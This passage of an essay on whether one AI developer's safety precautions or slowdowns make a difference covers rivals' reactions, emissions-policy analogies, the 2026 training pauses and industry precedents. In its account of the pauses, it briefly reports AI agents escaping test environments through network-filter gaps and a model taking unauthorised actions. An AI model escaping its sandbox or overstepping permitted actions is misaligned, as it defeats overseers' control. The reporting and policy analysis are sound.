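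For institutional erosion, the rule depends on how the damage happens. When staff lose skills by relying on AI, the losses add up across institutions, but if a court buys all its AI from one company, that company's design choices affect nearly all of that court's loss. Deliberate abuse is closer to the weakest-link rule, because anyone who wants to flood a public consultation with fake comments will look for the model that refuses least. Some remedies, such as the law schools' free legal databases, follow the best-shot rule.

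## How rivals' reactions cancel or multiply one firm's effort

Step 2 of the argument assumes that rivals carry on exactly as before, in which case one firm's effort would count in full. People who doubt that a single developer matters usually assume something stronger, that rivals will respond by taking less care or by selling whatever the careful firm refuses to sell. Optimists expect rivals to copy the careful firm.

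Economists call firms' efforts *strategic substitutes* if each firm's best response to more effort by the others is to reduce its own, and *strategic complements* if its best response is to increase it. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer used the terms in *Multimarket Oligopoly* to explain how a company's move in one market can change what its competitors do in another. Developers' efforts are substitutes if one publishes research on a common kind of attack and its rivals then cancel similar research, but complements if one publishes safety tests and customers start demanding the same tests from everyone.

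A race to the bottom involves complements, because one firm's cut in safety work gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs. Askell and colleagues note that how much the rivals lose from the first cut depends on how close the race is and how much each position in it is worth. By the same logic, one firm's extra care should take some pressure off the rest. It does in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, at least when neither team knows anything about capabilities. So anyone who fears a race to the bottom and also expects rivals to cancel a careful firm's effort has to explain why rivals would match a cut in safety work but offset an increase. One possible explanation is that a rival just behind the careful firm sees a chance to overtake it.

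### Adding up the reactions

Suppose there are *n* firms, and the harm depends on their total safety effort. One firm raises its effort by 1 and keeps it there. Each of the others changes its own effort by *b* for every unit change in its rivals' total effort. Efforts are substitutes if *b* is negative and complements if *b* is positive.

Call each follower's eventual change *d*. A follower sees the leader's increase of 1, plus a change of *d* by each of the *n* − 2 other followers. It responds with *b* times that sum:

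*d* = *b*(1 + (*n* − 2)*d*)

Solving for *d* gives *b*/(1 − *b*(*n* − 2)). The total change is the leader's 1 plus the changes of all *n* − 1 followers, which simplifies to

(1 + *b*)/(1 − *b*(*n* − 2))

With six firms, the results are as follows.

| *b* | Change by each of the five rivals | Change by all five | Total change, including the leader's 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **−1** | −0.20 | −1.00 | 0 |
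| **−0.5** | −0.17 | −0.83 | 0.17 |
| **−0.2** | −0.11 | −0.56 | 0.44 |
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **0.1** | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.83 |
| **0.2** | 1.00 | 5.00 | 6.00 |

When *b* is 0.1, each rival first adds 0.1. It then sees that the other four rivals have added 0.4 in total, so it adds another 0.04, then 0.016, and so on, and its total approaches 0.17. If *b* were 1/4, every round would be as large as the one before and the total would keep growing. A positive *b* therefore has to be below 1/4 for six firms to reach a stable result. In practice, firms would run out of money or useful things to do before their effort could grow without limit.

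Rivals cancel all of the leader's added effort only when *b* is −1, but mild reactions from many rivals can cancel most of it. When *b* is −0.2, each of five rivals cuts its effort by only 0.11, but together they cancel 56 per cent of what the leader added. Twenty rivals reacting in the same way would leave only 0.17 of the leader's 1. If efforts are substitutes, one firm's extra effort therefore raises the total more in an industry with a few developers than in a crowded one.

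*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds full offset in a model of companies that build products on an AI provider's system. These companies invest less in safety when the provider invests more. Suppose a company wants protection worth 10. By the paper's formula, it adds 6 if the provider supplies 4, and 3 if the provider supplies 7, so the provider's extra work does not change the total. Once the provider supplies more than 10, the company has nothing left to cut, and the total rises. The model covers a supplier and its customers, not rivals, and the paper also finds that competition over safety among the customers makes them invest more.

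Treating *b* as constant is a simplification, and so is adding up efforts, which is a poor fit when an attacker looks for the weakest model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* works out the equilibria when two players can only be always safe or always unsafe. If an unsafe player has less than about a 52 per cent chance of losing everything, being unsafe is best whatever the other player does. Between 52 and 92 per cent, each player does best by matching the other. Above 92 per cent, being safe is always best. Only in the middle range would one player's switch give the other a reason to follow.

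### One country cutting its emissions

Climate economists have studied unilateral action for much longer than AI researchers have. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, asked what happens if one country cuts its emissions by more than its own interests require. Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, explains that each country weighs the benefit of lower global emissions against the cost of its own cuts. The more other countries cut, the less it gains from a further cut of its own, so it cuts less.

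How much it relaxes depends on two rates. Let β be how fast the value of a further cut falls as the world's total cuts grow, and γ how fast the cost of a country's next tonne rises as it cuts more. Then *b* is −β/(β + γ), which lies between −1 and 0. The first country's cut therefore lowers total emissions, but by less than the cut itself. The other countries would offset it fully only if γ were zero, so that the next tonne cost them the same however much they cut.

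Sturm and Weimann (2004), in *Unilateral Emissions Abatement*, turned the model into a laboratory game with five countries. At first, the best choice for country 1 is to cut 30 units, and the best choice for each of the others is to cut 47, for a total of 218. If country 1 values clean air more, it cuts 40, each of the others drops to 46, and the total rises to 224. Country 1's ten extra units therefore raise the total by six, which matches the formula for five players and a *b* of −1/7.

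Hoel also found that a unilateral cut can backfire if the countries negotiate afterwards. The early cut weakens the leading country's bargaining position, and the countries may agree to cut so little that total emissions end up higher than without the early cut. An AI developer that hopes for an industry agreement might face the same problem, since it can't offer a safeguard it has already adopted in return for its rivals' promises.

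Hoel deliberately left out whether a good example could influence other countries. Brandt argues that it could if countries face similar costs. If one of them discovers that cutting is cheap, it can prove this by making a large cut, and the others may then cut more as well. But the country most likely to go first is the one that expects the most from the others, so it will tend to be disappointed.

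### Carbon leakage

Trade gives other countries further reasons to react. In *Free trade and global warming*, Copeland and Taylor (2005) split a country's best response to cuts elsewhere into three parts: free riding, a change in what it produces, and the effect of a change in its income. The second is *carbon leakage*, in which production and its emissions move to places with weaker rules. Many researchers use the term more broadly, for any rise in emissions elsewhere that a climate policy causes. A leakage rate of 27 per cent means emissions elsewhere rise by 27 tonnes for every 100 tonnes cut in one place.

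That average comes from *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), which reviewed 25 modelling studies with estimates from −8 to 90 per cent. The paper also reviewed studies of what happened after governments introduced such systems. It found no statistically significant effect on international trade, but companies did shift investment to places outside the schemes. The trade result may understate the effect, because most of those studies cover years when European governments gave vulnerable industries generous free permits.

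*How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) uses data on 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. It estimates a median leakage rate of about 3 per cent and an average of 14 per cent, with much higher rates for small open economies and for sectors such as basic metals. A typical unilateral policy therefore kept most of its effect, though there may be exceptions. Chen and colleagues cite a study of American electricity that estimated leakage at 42 per cent but included a warning that coal exports and extra gas production could push the total above 100 per cent, which would mean the policy raised emissions.

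Leakage falls as more countries take part. In the modelling studies, covering another 10 per cent of the world's emissions lowered the estimated leakage rate by nearly 5 percentage points. In one of them, leakage through lost competitiveness fell from 28 to 3 per cent if China joined the European Union's efforts. The effect also depends on which countries join, because a large producer that stays outside can absorb much of the displaced business.

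Rates below zero are possible because clean technology spreads too. *A Good Opening*, a study of climate action by the rich countries of the OECD, found that the size of their cuts can determine whether emissions elsewhere rise or fall. Under moderate targets, these countries invested in cleaner technologies that other countries then adopted, so emissions fell elsewhere. Under more ambitious targets, such as halving emissions from their 2005 level by 2050, fossil fuels became so cheap for other countries that the extra emissions outweighed the benefit of cleaner technology. A developer might see the same pattern if rivals copied its cheap safeguards but, when it adopted an expensive one, rushed to take advantage of the burden.

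The comparison with AI is loose, and some of the differences work against the careful firm. A steelmaker needs years to build a plant abroad, while some businesses could change their AI supplier within days. A low leakage rate in manufacturing is therefore good evidence against assuming that rivals always fully offset one firm's effort, but weak evidence about how quickly an AI developer would lose customers.

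### Leading by example in the laboratory

Economists have also tested whether people follow a good example when they would earn more by ignoring it. Gächter and Renner (2014), in *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, put 96 students into groups of four for ten rounds. In each round, every student received 20 tokens to keep or give to a group project. Each token given paid every member 0.4 tokens, so it cost the giver 0.6 but earned the group 1.6. In half the groups, a randomly chosen leader gave first, and the others saw the amount before they decided.

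Followers gave more when their leader gave more, but having a leader did not significantly change average giving, which was 9.64 tokens per person in groups with a leader and 10.24 in groups without one. Followers gave 1.63 tokens less than their leaders, and the leaders cut back over time. Leaders had the most influence in the first round. After that, followers' expectations depended more on what other followers had done than on the leader's latest contribution. If companies behave similarly, the first rival's response may affect other companies more than anything the leader does next.

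Larger collections of experiments are more encouraging. Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2023), in *Leading-by-example*, combined data from 14 studies. People gave 38 per cent of their tokens in groups without a leader and 51 per cent in groups with one, where leaders gave 60 per cent and followers 48. Eichenseer (2023), in *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments*, likewise found that leadership raised contributions, with followers giving about 79 per cent of what the leader gave. Leadership worked better when groups could also punish or reward their members.

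In Eisenkopf and Kölpin's data, each extra token from a leader was associated with about 0.7 more from each follower. If the leader's giving caused the followers' giving, an extra token in Gächter and Renner's game would bring 2.1 more from the three followers and return 1.24 to the leader, who would therefore gain by setting an example. But leaders' expectations probably explain part of the correlation. Gächter and Renner's leaders gave at least as much as they expected their followers to give, so a leader who correctly expected generous followers would give more without having made them generous.

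Sturm and Weimann's game was a harder test, because the players had a financial reason to do less when somebody else did more. A selfish leader who moves first should cut only 18 units instead of 30 and let the others make up part of the difference. But in 10 of the 12 groups with a leader, the leader cut by roughly the amount that was best for everyone. In three of those groups the other players followed the leader almost to the end, and in the other seven most of them took advantage of the leader. Total cuts were higher with a leader, at 297 and 282 in two versions of the game against 247 and 252 without one, but with so few groups the difference was not statistically significant.

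These players were mostly students with a few euros at stake, and they were not competing for customers. A company's managers answer to investors, and its rivals often gain from its sacrifices. The experiments are evidence that people sometimes follow an example even when they do not gain from it. For companies, though, a change in incentives is probably a safer basis than goodwill for predicting a positive *b*.

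### If we don't, someone else will

*Replaceability* is the claim that a rival will supply whatever one firm withholds. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the investor Marc Andreessen, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, the economist Tyler Cowen and others have made versions of the argument that a rival will press ahead if one firm slows down. In its strict form, replaceability means that rivals fully offset what the firm withholds, so *b* is −1. For example, if one of six developers gives up some business, each of the other five takes a fifth of it and the public sees no difference.

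Rivals can fully cancel a firm's refusal to sell only if they have equally capable products, enough spare capacity to serve the new customers, and no delay. Suppose a developer refuses to sell police forces a system that predicts who will join protests, and 100 forces would have used it from the start of the year. Only 80 of them consider a rival's system good enough, rivals can supply only 60 of those this year, and installation takes six months. First-year use is then equivalent to 30 forces using a system for the full year instead of 100, so the refusal prevents 70 per cent of the use that would have occurred. If the rivals improve their product and expand, the refusal might prevent none by the third year, but citizens and legislators would have had time to object.

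Spare capacity may be the hardest condition to meet when chips are scarce. In Gan's model, serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer all use the same computing power. A rival that takes on customers another firm has refused must buy more chips or take some from its research. The refusal slows the race slightly if those chips come from capabilities research, but it could do more harm than good if they come from safety research.

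The claim that rivals would replace whatever one developer withholds is most plausible for ordinary services that several developers offer at similar quality, such as drafting letters, and least plausible for what only the leading model can do. A developer that is six months ahead can withhold a new capability for about six months before anyone else can supply it. A developer that tells investors its product is far better than the competition also can't consistently excuse its conduct by telling the public that the competition would replace it at once.

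### What decides how rival developers react

If a measure takes little money or time, rivals can copy it without falling behind, and the first developer to adopt it shows how little it takes, as in Brandt's account of emissions cuts. A more demanding measure, such as protection against the most capable state-level hackers, lets rivals that skip it charge less or move faster.

Rivals also can't react to what they don't see. If a developer quietly improves its internal security, *b* is close to zero because rivals neither offset the improvement nor copy it. Publishing makes a reaction possible, but it could go either way. Rivals may treat a published safety method as a reason to stop working on their own methods, or customers may treat it as a standard that every supplier should meet. A developer that announces an expensive restriction also shows its rivals which of its customers will soon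 be dissatisfied.

Customers and staff can turn a safety measure into an advantage. If hospitals prefer a model that flags uncertain answers, a developer that builds one will take business from its rivals until they do the same. Similarly, if the best researchers want to work for careful companies, other companies have to become more careful to hire them. But a developer that slows down may also lose staff to its rivals, as Karnofsky fears.

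The length of the lead affects how soon rivals can respond and whether they want to. In the equilibrium with restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe, a firm that is behind always develops at full speed, so it can't speed up when the leader pauses. When firms are nearly level, a small sacrifice by one can change who is ahead, which gives the other more reason to exploit it. Shared danger can weaken that incentive. In Gan's model, when one lab slows down, the others do too, though by less. Gan cautions that this result depends on how the prize is divided.

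Nobody seems to have measured *b* for AI developers, and it probably varies between precautions, even within the same company. Checking legal documents for invented citations is fairly cheap and easy for customers to notice, and most law firms want it, so rivals would probably match it. An agent that stops to ask for approval is just as noticeable, but it slows customers down, and a rival could advertise that its own agent never interrupts. A developer would be wise to consider how rivals will react to each precaution before deciding whether to adopt it alone.

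## What happens when one developer slows down alone

Slowing down is probably the hardest precaution for a developer to take alone, since rivals can use the time to catch up or pull ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down somewhat in 2026. Neither came close to stopping, so their delays are only a mild test of the claim that acting alone is useless or harmful. But they are real cases, and forecasters have estimated how much time some of them gain.

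### The delays of 2026

OpenAI slowed down first, on 18 August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI paused frontier training efforts and shifted resources towards safety, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Axios reported that the pause covered some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, and was to last two weeks. By 11 September OpenAI had launched Astra, and use was so heavy that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

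The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An AI agent meant to look up information inside a closed test environment found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot on the internet. A monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It also abandoned the training run in which the escape happened and planned a new one with more measures against such behaviour.

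While that pause was still in force, OpenAI shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety pressures* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

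Anthropic also disclosed three cases in which Claude models had escaped a test environment, which it found after reviewing more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests. 北京商报 reported that the company moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training.

Anthropic took its larger step on 30 November, when Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files someone would need to steal to run it. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety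 work had not progressed enough by January. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical employees moved from frontier development to alignment and related projects.

Anthropic also began an experiment in which, after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research into making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes this as a small first step towards preventing AI from building better versions of itself without human guidance.

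Rivals responded mostly with statements. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Altman agreed within a day and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). Altman said the shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, 2026). On the day Anthropic announced its training delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing limits for all developers on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, which required much less of OpenAI than delaying its own model would have.

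OpenAI's pauses are hard to attribute to Anthropic's example, because the first came before Amodei's September essay and the second followed an escape at OpenAI itself. At a staff meeting before the essay appeared, Altman had also raised the idea of coordinating a pause with rival laboratories. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will find it difficult to get all frontier developers to agree on one.

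Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to Ortutay. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks and other news may have moved them, so the rise is weak evidence that slowing down does a developer little financial harm. But it does count against the idea that investors would abandon any company that delayed a model by six weeks.

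### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose worked example Gan borrowed, used its model of AI progress to estimate what Anthropic's steps would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the results for two milestones:

- A *superhuman AI researcher* matches the best people at AI research, so that AI can do all of it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They expect it in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows things down.
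- A *top-expert-dominating AI* can automate nearly all white-collar work.

The estimated delays in the table are medians, except for the last, and Lifland stresses that the longer wait is highly uncertain. The last row is a rough estimate for a different policy, which Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. The policy would limit the share of computing power that companies may spend on making AI more capable.

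| Step | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting one pretraining run six weeks late** | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| **A 14-day wait throughout takeoff** | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 weeks |
| | Top-expert-dominating AI | About 4 weeks |
| **A 60- to 90-day wait** | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 months |
| | Top-expert-dominating AI | About 3.5 to 5 months |
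| **A 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research** | The intelligence explosion | About a year |

"Takeoff" and "intelligence explosion" both refer to the period when AI speeds up its own development more and more.

Delaying a training run by six weeks set Anthropic back by only an estimated two or three days because its research continued. Suppose a company plans one large run for November and another for May, and only the second will produce a dangerous model. If it postpones the first run to January, its researchers can still spend the winter finding better training methods, and the second run may still start in May. The company loses only the help that the first model would have given its researchers in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model used for the two-to-three-day estimate slightly underestimates the delay.

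A waiting period affects the research directly because it keeps the newest model from the people and programs designing the next one. If researchers always work with a slightly older model, each new model arrives a little later and then goes through its own wait. A 14-day wait can therefore postpone the second milestone by four weeks.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model separately and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that research continues during the wait with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The 37-day delay would provide between a twentieth and a tenth of that time, and the 126-day delay between a sixth and a third. Gould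 and Bostock's results do not independently confirm Lifland's, because both come from the same AI Futures Project model.

A longer wait would do more. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested letting companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. According to *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), caps on computing power work sooner than waits, but waits have longer-term benefits, so the best policy might combine them.

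How much of this applies to one company acting alone depends on which developers must wait. Amodei proposes the 60- to 90-day wait as a law, which would also cover Anthropic's American competitors. Lifland's estimate for that wait generously assumes that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. The 14-day wait applies only to Anthropic, and only to models that advance the frontier. A forecast of when some developer will first reach a capability moves by the full two weeks only if the wait applies to every developer that might otherwise reach it first.

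For instance, suppose Anthropic would have automated its research on 1 May and a rival on 11 May. If a setback delays Anthropic by two weeks, to 15 May, the world gains only ten days, because the rival still succeeds on 11 May. If the rival would have succeeded on 3 May, the world gains two days. If the rival was ahead all along, the world gains no time unless Anthropic's delay also slows the rival.

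Anthropic's steps have little direct effect on when dangerous AI arrives, perhaps almost none. But Anthropic said it delayed training mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Six weeks of work by 100 more people could make the next model safer even if it arrived on almost the same day, and a forecast of dates doesn't measure that benefit.

### What others infer from a pause

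A pause could also change the timing indirectly, by changing what rivals, governments and the public believe. Karnofsky disagrees with Williams and Freund of GovAI about how this would work.

Karnofsky worries that a developer may be unable to show that its model is safe long before it can persuade anyone else that the model is dangerous. Anthropic had this problem with chemical and biological weapons. In May 2025 it activated stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after extensive work that included a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that if a company stopped development in that situation, most people would think it was crying wolf. Policymakers might then take the next warning less seriously.

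He also thinks a company has more influence when it is winning, just as an offer of a draw in chess means more from the player with the better position. If a developer stops and falls behind, its calls for a general slowdown may sound like the complaints of a loser. He can still imagine future evidence or politics that would justify a unilateral pause.

Williams and Freund, by contrast, think a pause would have been a credible signal. Under Anthropic's current policy, the company could publish a report concluding that the risk is unacceptably high and release the model anyway, and they expect this would not provoke the same reaction as a pause. One possible reason is that a company gives up revenue and part of its lead when it pauses, but little when it publishes a report. They also thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have kept its old promise.

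Both views fit the same piece of probability theory. Suppose that outsiders think there is a 30 per cent chance that a developer has seen serious evidence of danger. They expect a developer with such evidence to pause 80 per cent of the time, and one without it to pause 10 per cent of the time. If the developer then pauses, they should raise their estimate from 30 per cent to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 77 per cent

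But if people think a developer without any evidence would pause 60 per cent of the time, for publicity or out of excessive caution, the same formula gives only 36 per cent. A pause is therefore a strong signal when people believe the company would not have paused without good reason. They have more reason to believe this if the company gives something up by pausing, or if there is evidence that outsiders can examine.

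OpenAI's pauses came with such evidence, because its agents had broken out. They happened as political pressure on the industry was growing, and the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives met President Trump at the White House. The incidents might have produced the same pressure without any pause, so the timing doesn't show that pausing added much.

Anthropic's November delay is closer to the case that worries Karnofsky, since the company cited no incident. Altman and Brockman did not treat it as a false alarm, and voiced similar concerns the same day. Some journalists were less impressed by the industry's warnings. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, joked about the head of a leading AI laboratory wishing that somebody could do something about the speed of AI progress. The suspicion is that the companies don't mean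 what they say, which is a different problem from raising false alarms. A longer or more costly pause might help to dispel that suspicion.

A developer that pauses could also lose some of its influence over its rivals. Amodei argues that a company can move others towards better practices more easily if it leads, but admits that it can still do so to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz (2026) responds to this admission in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic's pursuit of the lead encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that a company could set an example from second place. If he is right, Anthropic could slow down more than it has and still influence its rivals.

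### Whether American developers can slow down without China

Amodei thinks stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants to slow development down instead, and believes the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland reads him as implying that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough.

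Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because they doubt that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI. The American lead over China is much shorter than that. The forecasters would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China's leaders were determined to race regardless, they think American developers should resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

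Both sides would have American developers slow down before there is an international agreement, and Amodei's September plan also included coordination with China. They differ over how much time safety requires. But Amodei's own figures are a problem for a purely domestic slowdown. He puts the American lead at no more than six to twelve months in most cases, and hopes for an extra year or two for safety work. If American developers took all of that time and Chinese developers kept their pace, the Americans would lose their lead before they finished the work.

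However, Lifland and colleagues argue in their August proposals that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced models and methods to steal. Copying can help a follower catch up with the leader but not pass it, so this effect should be strongest when the gap is nearly closed.

The lead may also be a poor measure of the American advantage. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and that this will matter more as AI takes over research. More computing power means more AI researchers and more experiments at once, so the United States could slow down and then speed up again faster than China. He considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while American companies could not.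 If the largest American developer had a quarter of the country's total, its advantage over a pooled Chinese project would be a little over two to one.

A single company has less room to slow down than the whole country does. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which is why Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial". Neither Parrack's argument nor export controls on chips would help Anthropic against OpenAI. A developer acting alone could delay by weeks, or perhaps a few months if it was well ahead, but a year's delay would probably mean giving up the lead.

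### When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms

A developer can also refuse to allow some uses of its models without slowing down, and a dispute in early 2026 showed how quickly rivals may step in. The US Department of Defense wanted Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of Claude, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

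Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department's classified networks. For the contract, this is close to the replaceability described in the previous section. Replacing Claude in practice was slower. Trump allowed up to six months to phase it out, which suggests that the department could not switch suppliers immediately.

OpenAI may not have supplied what Anthropic had refused. Altman said that OpenAI's agreement also reflected a ban on mass domestic surveillance and a requirement that humans be responsible for the use of force. Critics thought the wording left too much to existing law, and within days OpenAI added an explicit restriction on surveilling Americans. So OpenAI took the business, but it also adopted part of the position over which Anthropic had lost the contract. The contract's wording can't guarantee how the department will use the models, and a government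 that wanted an unrestricted system could look for another supplier.

The dispute therefore supports a narrower claim than "someone else will do it". Anthropic could not deny the department a capable AI model, since other companies were willing to sell one. But its refusal made two particular uses a public issue, and its competitor then had to explain its position on them. The government's response also showed every other developer how much a refusal could harm a company, which may make another refusal less likely.

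## Firms in other industries that changed common practice

The AI industry is young, so there has been little time to see which practices spread from one developer to the rest. In some older industries, a single company seems to have changed what all the others did. If so, step 2 of the argument, that others carry on as before, does not always hold.

For each case we need to know what the industry did before, what the firm changed, how others reacted, what other pressures favored the change, and what would probably have happened without the firm. Success stories usually leave out the last two, but the difference the firm made depends on them. Suppose a carmaker introduces a safety feature in 2000 and all its rivals have it by 2010. If a law would have required the feature from 2012 anyway, the carmaker brought universal protection forward by two years and gave some drivers protection earlier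 than that. Simply comparing 2000 with 2010 would make its effect look much larger.

### Tesla's charging plug

Electric cars in North America used to have incompatible plugs. Tesla had its own, while most other carmakers used the Combined Charging System (CCS). Tesla published its design in *Opening the North American Charging System* (November 2022) and invited everyone to use it. By Tesla's count, cars with its plug outnumbered CCS cars two to one, and its fast-charging network had 60 per cent more posts than all the CCS networks combined.

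The rush to adopt the plug began six months later, when Ford made a deal that gave its drivers access to Tesla's chargers. General Motors followed in June 2023, gaining access to 12,000 of them (Fortune, 2023). Most other big carmakers then joined, persuaded by access to the network, according to newmobility.news' *NACS becomes official charging standard in North America* (2023). Volkswagen held out until December, when the engineering body SAE International published a technical report that began to turn the plug into an open standard.

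A carmaker could gain from switching even if no other carmaker did. According to Tesla, its network had 160 posts for every 100 CCS posts. A car that could use only Tesla's network would have more places to charge than one that could use only CCS, and a car with an adapter could use both. Ford and General Motors had to rely on a competitor's chargers, but they gained access to a larger network.

The government was also pushing for shared charging. Tesla had already promised the Biden administration that it would gradually open its network to other cars, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla's Charging Connector May Become The New Standard After All*. The US Joint Office of Energy and Transportation (2023) worked with SAE for six months to standardize Tesla's plug unusually quickly. Without Tesla's offer, North America would probably have settled on CCS, since most other carmakers already used it.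 Tesla mainly affected which plug became standard and how soon drivers of other cars could use its chargers.

The equipment has changed more slowly than the announcements suggest. *The shift to NACS*, published in January 2026 by the charging industry association CharIN, put the share of non-Tesla electric cars sold with the new port at roughly one in five. At the end of 2025, CCS still made up 75 per cent of the ports on other companies' networks and Tesla's plug only 5 per cent, according to The Truth About Cars' *EV Fast-Charging Ports Grow by 30,000 as EV Sales Fall Off*. The plug is still spreading, and General Motors has now brought it to South Korea (권 (2026), in *충전 표준도 테슬라가 주도···현대차·국내 충전업계도 변화 압박*). But with Chinese carmakers about to enter its market, Canada's government has issued non-binding guidance asking manufacturers to keep to the two existing plugs (Vorano (2026), in *Ottawa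 urges automakers to stick with NACS, CCS1 charging*).

Tesla made no obvious sacrifice. It gained paying customers from other brands, and its prices for drivers without a membership rose by 15 per cent in a year (Lewis, 2026, *Tesla still leads US fast-charger growth*).

### Volvo's seat belt

In the 1950s hardly anyone but racing drivers wore a seat belt. The usual two-point belt could cause severe internal injuries in a fast crash, according to HISTORY.com's *U.S. patent issued for three-point seatbelt*. In 1958 Volvo hired Nils Bohlin, who had worked on aircraft ejector seats. He designed a belt that crossed the chest and hips and could be fastened with one hand. A three-point belt, the Griswold, already existed, but Volvo credits Bohlin's geometry with keeping his belt in place under load.

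Volvo fitted the three-point seat belt as standard in its Nordic cars in 1959 and in all its cars by 1963. It also let other carmakers use the patent for free. Volvo says it did this immediately, while Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* seems to place the decision around 1963.

Other carmakers were slow to follow Volvo. Seat belts became standard in new American cars from 1968, when a federal requirement took effect, according to SlashGear's *Why Volvo Gave Away The Use Of Their Most Valuable Invention*. The three-point belt was standard in all production cars only by the end of the 1970s, according to This Day in Automotive History's *July 10, 1962*. Carmakers therefore took up to twenty years to adopt a proven design they could copy for free.

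Volvo's buyers were sceptical of the three-point belt at first, partly because they remembered the awkward and less effective two-point belt. It took the company until 1967 to persuade them that people in the back needed belts. A rival that left the belts out would therefore have saved money and probably lost few sales.

A seat belt also protects only drivers who fasten it. In the early 1980s most American drivers still didn't, although carmakers had followed Volvo's example by then. Seat-belt use rose mainly after governments made it compulsory.

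Volvo's American patent on the three-point belt was issued in July 1962 and, under the 17-year term then in force, was due to expire in July 1979. If Volvo had enforced it, rivals could have paid royalties or fitted a worse belt until then, and regulators who wanted three-point belts would have had to make every carmaker deal with Volvo. By giving the design away, Volvo made the later laws easier to pass and cheaper to obey. That may have saved a great many lives, but it is not evidence that competitors follow a good example without a law.

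### Free certificates and browser warnings

HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, which prevents others on the network from reading or altering pages in transit. To use it, a site needs a certificate, a file in which an organisation called a certificate authority vouches for the site's identity.

*Let's Encrypt*, by Aas, Barnes and colleagues, reports that between 55 and 70 per cent of web page loads were unencrypted in 2015. The five largest commercial certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a basic certificate. Administrators often took more than an hour to install one, and many made mistakes. About a fifth of certificates expired before anyone renewed them.

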